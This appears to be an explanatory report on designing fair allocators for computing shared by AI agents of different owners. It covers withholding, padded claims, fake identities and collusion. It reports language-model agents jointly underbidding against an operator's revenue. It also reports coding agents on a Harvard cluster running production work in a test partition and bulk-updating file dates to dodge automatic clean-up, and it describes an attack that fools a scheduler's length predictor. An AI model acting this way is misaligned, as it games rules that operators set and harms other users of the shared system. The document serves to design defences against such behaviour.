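| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 1.13 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.10 | 1.21 | 0.34 |

Agent 1 reached the second row early in one game and kept its bid at 0.10, reasoning that it was already earning more than at the start and that the rival would probably follow. Over repeated games, the agents settled near the outcome with the highest joint payoff.

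Yao and colleagues describe this as a tendency of language-model agents to cooperate, but in the sharing game the strategy was given in the prompt. The result shows that the agents can underbid jointly without talking to each other, but not that they would come up with the strategy themselves. Their cooperation also weakened as the end approached. In a related game, where two firms choose how much to produce, an agent began to take more than its cooperative share in the ninth of ten rounds and played its selfish best response in the last.

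Low bids benefit the participants, but an operator who relied on the bids for revenue would lose almost all of it. When the agents value the resource equally, as here, low bids do not make the division worse, because any common bid gives them equal shares. The division could get worse when their values differ, since the allocator has only the bids to tell them apart. In the production game, agents with slightly different values still chose similar quantities and switched to selfish play only when the gap was large. If agents did this in the sharing game, they would send the allocator nearly equal bids for unequal needs.

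Groups of more than two agents still cooperated on low bids when each agent could see every individual bid. When they saw only the total, they no longer came close to the best joint outcome and played somewhat erratically, even though an agent needs only the total to work out its own payoff.

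## Carrying the kidney remedies over to AI allocators

The agents in Yao and colleagues' sharing game paid for what they received, but hospitals may not pay for kidneys. Other conditions also change when AI agents acting for different owners report to an allocator. The table compares kidney exchange with a pool of computing machines shared by several firms, where each firm's agent reports the firm's machines and jobs.

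| Condition | Hospitals | Firms sharing machines |
|---|---|---|
| Money may change hands | No | Between firms, yes; inside one organisation, often not |
| The allocator can check claims | Blood type, yes; pairs kept at home, no | Computing power used, yes; urgency and machines kept at home, no |
| Participants can do the work alone | Yes, with enough pairs | Yes, with machines of their own |
| Each participant is small | Mostly | Often not |
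| Dealings repeat | For many years | A firm may stay, but its agents come and go |
| One owner can pose as many | Hardly | Easily |
| The reporter wants what the owner wants | Mostly | Depends on the model and the prompt |

### Two firms and two machines

Firm A has two machines and two jobs that each fill a machine. Firm B has no machines and two jobs that each need half a machine. Working alone, A completes two jobs and B completes none.

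If A reports everything, an allocator that maximises completed jobs puts both of B's jobs on one machine and one of A's on the other. This completes three jobs, but only one is A's. A does better by leaving both machines out of the pool. Reporting only one machine would not help, because B's jobs would fill it and A would still complete only one job.

| Rule | A's jobs | B's jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
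| Largest total, A reports everything | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Largest total, A withholds its machines | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Largest total with a floor of 2 for A | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The floor makes the allocation individually rational, so A has no reason to leave, but the pool then completes no more jobs than A would have alone.

A credit can keep the total at 3. Suppose A accepts one completed job in the first round, its other job waits, and the allocator records that B owes A one machine for one round. In the second round, A has two new jobs plus the one that waited, while B has rented a machine and has no jobs. If B hands the machine over, A completes 3 jobs, which brings it to 4 over the two rounds, the same as it would have completed alone, and B has gained 2 completed jobs. If B keeps the machine, A ends with 3 jobs instead of 4 and will probably withhold from then on.

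Even when B returns what it borrowed, A only breaks even, and one of its jobs finishes a round late. A would therefore want more than one machine back for each one it lends.

If firm B never has a machine, it cannot repay in kind, but it can pay money. B gains two jobs and A loses one, so if every job is worth the same, any price between the value of one job and the value of two leaves both firms better off.

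Rewarding each firm with the marginal product of what it brings would require outside funds. Removing either machine or either of B's jobs lowers the number of completed jobs from 3 to 2, while removing one of A's jobs changes nothing. The marginal products therefore add up to 4, but the pool completes only 3 jobs. Small kidney platforms have the same problem, which is why Agarwal and colleagues' reward formula needed a correction for them.

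### Prices, tokens and debts

Between firms, money makes some of the strongest remedies available. The payments that Dai and colleagues designed for repeated allocation need no legal exemption when the item is computer time. Simple prices also discourage exaggeration. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the companies that run language models for customers. They offer dedicated machines, reserved capacity, priority and standard service, and discounted tiers that may be slow. Because priority costs more, customers who can wait have a reason to say so.

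Departments of one company or university often share machines without paying each other, so a points account is still useful there. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) studies owners who each put a fixed number of units into a pool and draw on it as their needs change. In one example, three owners contribute one unit each. The first two want 2 units in each of three rounds, while the third wants nothing for two rounds and then 6 units. A common rule divides each round's units as equally as demand allows and ignores the past. Over the three rounds, the first two owners receive 4 units each and the third receives 1, although each wanted 6 in total. Zahedi and Freeman's rule credits the third owner for the units it lent and gives it all 3 units in the last round, so each owner ends up with 3.

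Credits give owners a new reason to misreport. Zahedi and Freeman prove that no rule can honour such credits, use all the capacity that somebody wants, treat owners alike and be strategyproof. In the proof, an owner that needs 1 unit in the first round claims to need none. It loses that unit, but the credit brings it an extra half unit in the second round and 1 more in the fifth, so its total rises from 4 to 4.5. An owner would have to foresee the other owners' needs to plan this. Zahedi and Freeman's rule guarantees that an owner never gains within a round by misreporting in that round.

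Their credits would not solve the two-firm problem. An owner that is not in debt can always reclaim its own units, so firm A would get both machines in the first round and the total would be 2. The rule mainly governs idle capacity. A kidney points account also lets the allocator use an easy pair that the hospital could have used itself.

People seem able to use a token system without playing it perfectly. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, recruited participants online, paired them at random over many rounds and had them bid credits that they could not trade for anything else. Almost everyone did at least as well as under random allocation. Some benefit remained even when participants' bids were 3 or 4 credits away from the best strategy on average. The experiment did not test whether language models would do as well.

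A debt can be collected only if the debtor still exists when it falls due. Hospitals last for decades, but the median age of agent processes on a Harvard computing cluster was 7.5 days, according to *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*. The account therefore has to belong to the agent's owner, and it may make sense for an allocator to require a deposit from a newcomer like firm B before lending it A's machine.

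### Owners with machines of their own

Real owners have behaved like firm A. In *HiveD*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2020) studied clusters of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models. Several teams, called tenants, had paid for each cluster, and each team had a quota equal to its contribution. They found that some tenants waited up to 1,000 minutes longer for GPUs than they would have in a private cluster the size of their quota. According to their conference slides, real users were "reverting to private clusters".

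The cause was the position of the free GPUs. A job that needs four GPUs can run five times slower when they are spread across machines than when they are close together in one machine. Other tenants' jobs left gaps all over the cluster, so a tenant within its quota of four might find four free GPUs in four different machines. The tenant could get the number of GPUs in its quota, but not necessarily the speed it could have had alone.

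HiveD reserves groups of neighbouring GPUs for each tenant. It guarantees that the shared cluster can serve any sequence of requests that the tenant's private cluster could have served. Low-priority jobs may use idle GPUs until the tenant wants them. In tests on 96 GPUs, HiveD removed every case of a tenant doing worse than it would have on a private cluster, and jobs took about as long overall as they did without the guarantee. Microsoft had used it for more than a year on over 1,000 GPUs.

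The floor eliminated a third of the jobs in the two-firm example but almost none in a large cluster, where the allocator had many interchangeable units to choose from, as in large kidney pools.

Zhao and colleagues also simulated what happens when tenants leave, using two months of records from a cluster with 2,232 GPUs and 11 tenants. They removed the tenants that waited longer in the shared cluster than they would have in a private one. These were two large tenants with 37% of the quota, and the remaining nine then waited much longer.

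Those two tenants also show why the kidney rules for large pools work less well here. The Bonus mechanism relies on no single report changing the odds much, but a report from a tenant with a fifth of a cluster can change them a great deal. Participants don't need to be small for floors to work, or for payments that make honest reporting the best choice whatever the others report. Mix and Match doesn't need small participants either, but it works only for exchanges between two pairs, and a machine can hold any number of jobs.

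Holding an easy case in reserve until after the central match is less attractive when allocating machine time, because an unused hour is lost, whereas a donor who waits a month can still give a kidney.

### Inflated needs

Suppose firm B exaggerates by saying that each of its jobs needs a whole machine. The allocator then has four apparently equal jobs for two machines. If it breaks ties at random, B can expect to complete 1 job instead of 2, so lying leaves B worse off.

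Padding the list works better. If B adds two trial runs that it barely needs, the allocator fills both machines with B's four half-machine jobs, which gives it a count of 4 completed jobs, and runs none of A's. A floor for A would prevent this, and a credit account would discourage it, because B would owe A two machines instead of one.

Users of shared clusters did similar things long before AI agents. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a set of talk slides by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, gives two cases. A cloud provider set separate quotas for map and reduce, the two stages of large data-processing jobs. Some users found that the map quota was low and ran their map work in the reduce slots. A search company gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, for example 80% of the time, and users ran empty loops to reach the target.

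An allocator designed to keep every resource busy gives users a reason to overstate their needs. Suppose a cluster has 100 processors and 100 GB of memory, and two users have tasks that each need 1 processor and 2 GB. Memory runs out after 50 tasks, leaving half of the processors idle. If one user claims to need 2 processors per task, 50 of its tasks appear to use the whole cluster, so the allocator gives them priority.

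Ghodsi and colleagues proposed dominant resource fairness in 2011 as a remedy. A user's dominant resource is the one it takes the largest share of, and the rule keeps these largest shares equal across users. Suppose a cluster has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of user 1's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, so its dominant resource is memory. Each of user 2's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, so its dominant resource is processors. The rule gives user 1 three tasks, which use 12 GB, and user 2 two tasks, which use 6 processors, so each user gets two thirds of its dominant resource.

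If user 1 claims 6 GB per task, each task counts as a third of the memory, and user 1 gets only two tasks because the next one doesn't fit. That is one fewer than user 1 would get by telling the truth. The rule is strategyproof against false statements of need, and it also gives each of n users at least 1/n of some resource. A simpler rule, which equalises each user's total use of all resources, does not guarantee that 1/n share. In a cluster with 70 processors and 70 GB, it can leave one of two users with 30 of each, while an even split would give that user 35 of each.

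The allocator can measure what each user consumes instead of asking for these numbers. Under dominant resource fairness, an empty loop counts towards the user's share, so running one leaves room for fewer real tasks. Computing needs are therefore much easier to audit than a balloon pump or a search result. *Diamond Agent* (2026) applies this approach to requests that an AI writes. The system treats each request as a proposal and uses fixed rules and past measurements to decide what to grant. For one job, the AI asked for between 2 and 16 processors alongside one GPU. The job took 148 seconds with 2 processors and 146 with 16, so later requests could have a lower upper limit.

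An allocator can't rely on measuring a job when it must decide before the job has run. Many systems that serve language models try to run short requests first to reduce the average wait, so they have to predict how long each answer will be. In *Jumping the Line*, Dai, Shahout and Sharif (2026) altered requests so that one such predictor underestimated the length of the answers. The predicted length fell by up to 83%, while the actual length changed much less. The altered requests finished up to 1.53 times faster on average and could delay other users' requests.

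The test gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and the predictor, and each of its five workloads had only 25 requests, so it shows what an attacker could do but not how common such attacks are. Sorting the predictions into a few broad groups reduced the attacker's advantage. Another remedy would be to charge by the answer's actual length, which the allocator knows once the job ends.

Neither measuring nor charging afterwards reveals a machine that firm A never reported. Checks against misreporting are stronger for AI allocators than for kidney exchange, but withholding is just as hard to detect.

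### One owner, many agents

A hospital cannot easily pretend to be two hospitals, but *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that anyone can duplicate an AI agent at almost no cost, and that the methods for proving that an account belongs to a unique human don't carry over to agents. Computer scientists call one actor posing as many a Sybil attack. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or nearly 90 agents per person, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

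Suppose firm A splits into two identities, each with one machine and one job. Each identity could complete 1 job alone, so their floors add up to 2 jobs, the same as firm A's floor before the split. In general, splitting cannot raise the sum of the floors, because a firm can always complete at least as many jobs as its parts could complete separately.

A participant can gain by splitting into several identities under a rule that gives every participant an equal chance of a machine. With two participants and two machines, A and B get one machine each, and A completes 1 job while B completes 2. If A poses as two participants, each of the three has a two-thirds chance of a machine. A's expected number of jobs rises to 4/3, B's falls to 4/3, and the total falls from 3 to about 2.67. As A adds more identities, its expected number approaches 2.

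Dominant resource fairness has the same weakness, because it counts users. If user 2 in the cluster with 9 processors registers twice, all three apparent users end up with 40% of their dominant resource. User 2 then holds 80% of the processors instead of 67%. (This calculation allows fractions of a task.)

Fernandez (2026), in *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems*, gives the general formula. If an allocator treats all N agents alike, an owner of m agents receives m/N of the capacity. For example, if ten owners have ten agents each and one adds 100 more, that owner's share rises from 10% to 110/200, or 55%. A quota for each owner removes the gain, but the allocator must know who owns which agent. Without this information, no rule can guarantee owners equal shares.

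In current research on scheduling for AI agents, Lee and colleagues define a fair share for each task that a user starts and divide it among the helper agents that the task creates. With 8 workers and 4 tasks, each task is entitled to 2 workers. A task that creates 8 helpers gets a quarter of a worker for each, so the extra helpers don't increase its share. But a user who starts a second task gets a second share.

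Finding the right unit to count is also hard in practice. On the Harvard cluster, each command an agent runs starts a new process, and one user may direct several agents. The cluster's researchers conclude that neither the process nor the account is the right unit for limiting use.

An allocator could instead make identities expensive, for instance by requiring a deposit. *Identity Amortization* (2026) warns that an owner may pay such a cost only once for many identities. For example, a phone number that verifies one account may also verify others.

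Several kidney remedies are weaker with AI agents because one owner can open many accounts. The owner can enter a lottery many times. If each new account starts with free points or may go into debt, an owner can use up the points or credit in one account and open another. Firm B could borrow Firm A's machine, disappear and return under a new name. Invented customers also undermine reputation penalties. Yang and colleagues tested a penalty that began once about 7.5% of buyers complained. A seller with 175 complaints from 1,000 buyers could get below that limit by inventing 1,334 satisfied buyers.

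Separate owners can get the same result by cooperating. In the earlier example of Dai and colleagues' payments, the winner paid 0.6, of which 0.5 was the runner-up's net value. If the runner-up is a friend or a second identity, it can report a value of 0.3 instead of 0.8. Its net value is then zero, and the winner pays only 0.1. The random price checks penalize the false report, but with two participants and blocks of 100 rounds, the runner-up loses only about 0.0006 per round on average, while the pair saves 0.5 each time.

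Payments of this kind became more effective when money became available, but they lose some of that effectiveness when participants can collude or create false identities. Guaranteed minimums based on what each owner contributes are harder to exploit, because a false identity has no machines to contribute.

### Agents with other aims than their owners

A payment works only if the agent responds to it in its owner's interest. Yao and colleagues found that a payoff combining the agent's own profit, some weight on the others' estimated profits, and a penalty for choosing quantities far from the others' could describe their agents' choices. The weight on others' profits dropped to almost nothing after a rival stopped cooperating. When the prompt did not say how many rounds there would be, the agents' play became unstable and depended heavily on the model.

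An allocator designed for selfish agents may therefore get the wrong answer when agents care about each other's profits. Such agents might report more generously than their owners would like, or might cooperate against the operator, as they did when they lowered their bids together.

Agents may also bend rules without being asked to by their owners. In July 2026, people running coding agents made up 19.5% of the users on the Harvard cluster but submitted 55.8% of the jobs. Agents used the partition reserved for tests, which has a faster turnaround, more than twice as often as their share of all jobs would predict. Much of this was probably real testing, since agents try things out more often than people. But the researchers also saw production work there, which resembles the abuse of trial priority they warned about. Some agents updated the dates on files in bulk to keep the cluster's automatic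 clean-up from deleting them.

The logs do not show whether the users knew. A fine or a lost credit falls on the owner, who may learn of it weeks later while the agent carries on, so limits that the system enforces directly should work better than penalties. The Harvard researchers suggest that a scheduler should cap the size and length of trial jobs and withdraw the priority when a job does not behave like a trial.

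### Tests before launch

**Simulated withholding.** A designer can let simulated participants hide their easy cases and see whether they gain. Toulis and Parkes (2018), in *Long-term causal effects of economic mechanisms on agent incentives*, did this for eight hospitals and two kidney rules. The first rule picks at random among the allocations with the most transplants, and the second, their own, gives up some transplants to make reporting worthwhile. As in Ashlagi and Roth's simulations, a hospital that withholds reports only the pairs it cannot match internally. The table gives the average number of a hospital's pairs that receive kidneys.

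| | Largest total: report all | Largest total: withhold | Adjusted rule: report all | Adjusted rule: withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other seven report all | 10.30 | 11.21 | 9.88 | 9.85 |
| The other seven withhold | 8.24 | 9.76 | 9.94 | 9.58 |

A test with honest hospitals would favour the first rule over the adjusted rule, by 10.30 to 9.88. But under the first rule each hospital gains by withholding, no matter what the others do, so all of them can be expected to withhold, which gives 9.76. Under the adjusted rule they report everything and get 9.88. The designer should compare 9.76 with 9.88, which favours the adjusted rule by only about 1%.

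A short pilot can miss most of a rule's effect. Toulis and Parkes also simulated hospitals that learned by trial and error which strategy worked best. The share of hospitals reporting fully was 10 percentage points higher under the adjusted rule after 5 rounds, and 44 points higher after 100 rounds.

For AI agents, the simulation should use the models and prompts that owners are likely to use, and should include a program that picks the most profitable report. Zhou and colleagues' agents lied more once they had a calculator, so a model that reports honestly in a test may do so only because it is bad at arithmetic. The simulation should also let one owner register several times and let two owners coordinate.

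**Compare the reported mix with the expected mix.** Nobody can see what a participant has withheld, but withholding changes what remains. Suppose an honest firm of a certain kind has a spare machine to report in 60% of rounds, and a withholding firm reports one in only 20%. If the two kinds of firm are equally common, a firm that reports no machine in one round is withholding with probability

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 67%.

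After five such rounds in a row, the probability is 97%, provided that the rounds are independent.

Toulis and Parkes used the same logic on simulated hospitals. When honest and withholding hospitals sent clearly different reports, the method estimated the difference between the two rules after 5 rounds at 0.12, close to the true 0.10. When the reports looked alike, it estimated 0.02. A designer should therefore check in advance, on simulated data, whether honest and withholding reports differ enough to tell apart.

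The designer also has to estimate the expected mix from something other than the reports. For hospitals, the estimate comes from blood-type frequencies in the population. No such national statistics exist for firms, so the designer might use purchase records or usage logs from before the pool existed, when nobody had a reason to hide a machine. Even then, a firm with an unusual workload can look like one that withholds machines, so a mismatch is a better reason to question a firm than to penalize it.

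A designer can estimate each participant's outside option, which is what it would achieve alone, and compare that with what the allocator gives it. Lee and colleagues do this for language-model agents by dividing the time a task takes on shared machines, including waiting, by the time it would take alone. They estimate the time alone from measurements on an empty machine, with an average error of about 2% or less.

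A high ratio of shared to solo running time may only mean that the system is busy, so they also compare each task with an equal share. Suppose a task needs 10 minutes alone but takes 30 on a shared machine, where it was entitled to half the speed. It ran 3 times slower than it would have alone. In those 30 minutes, an equal share would have given it 15 minutes of work, 1.5 times the 10 it got. Their scheduler, Duru, gives priority to the tasks furthest behind their equal share. This reduced the factor for the worst-treated 1% of tasks by an average of 44%, with total output between 92% and 127% of the comparison system's.

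*Justitia* (2025) uses a similar measure, which compares finishing time in a cluster shared by N users with finishing time when running alone on 1/N of the cluster. Promising a finishing time gives an allocator more freedom than promising an equal share at every moment. When two agents merged documents at the same time, running one first reduced the average time from 210 to 166 seconds, and neither finished later than it would have with equal shares.

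Averages can hide losses among the participants most likely to leave. Zahedi and Freeman tested four sharing rules on records from a Google cluster, with 50 owners and 500 rounds. Total use was the same under all four. Under two rules that favour whoever has received least so far, about 36% of owners did worse than they would have with their own machines, though the worst-off lost only about 4% on average. Under the other two, including Zahedi and Freeman's, nobody did worse.

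For a firm that owns machines, the comparison should use those machines, not an equal share of the pool. Firm A's equal share of the two machines is one, but it can use two by leaving. Firm B's outside option isn't fixed at zero, because B can rent a machine from a cloud company. If rental prices fall, that option becomes more valuable, and the pool may lose members even if its rules stay the same.
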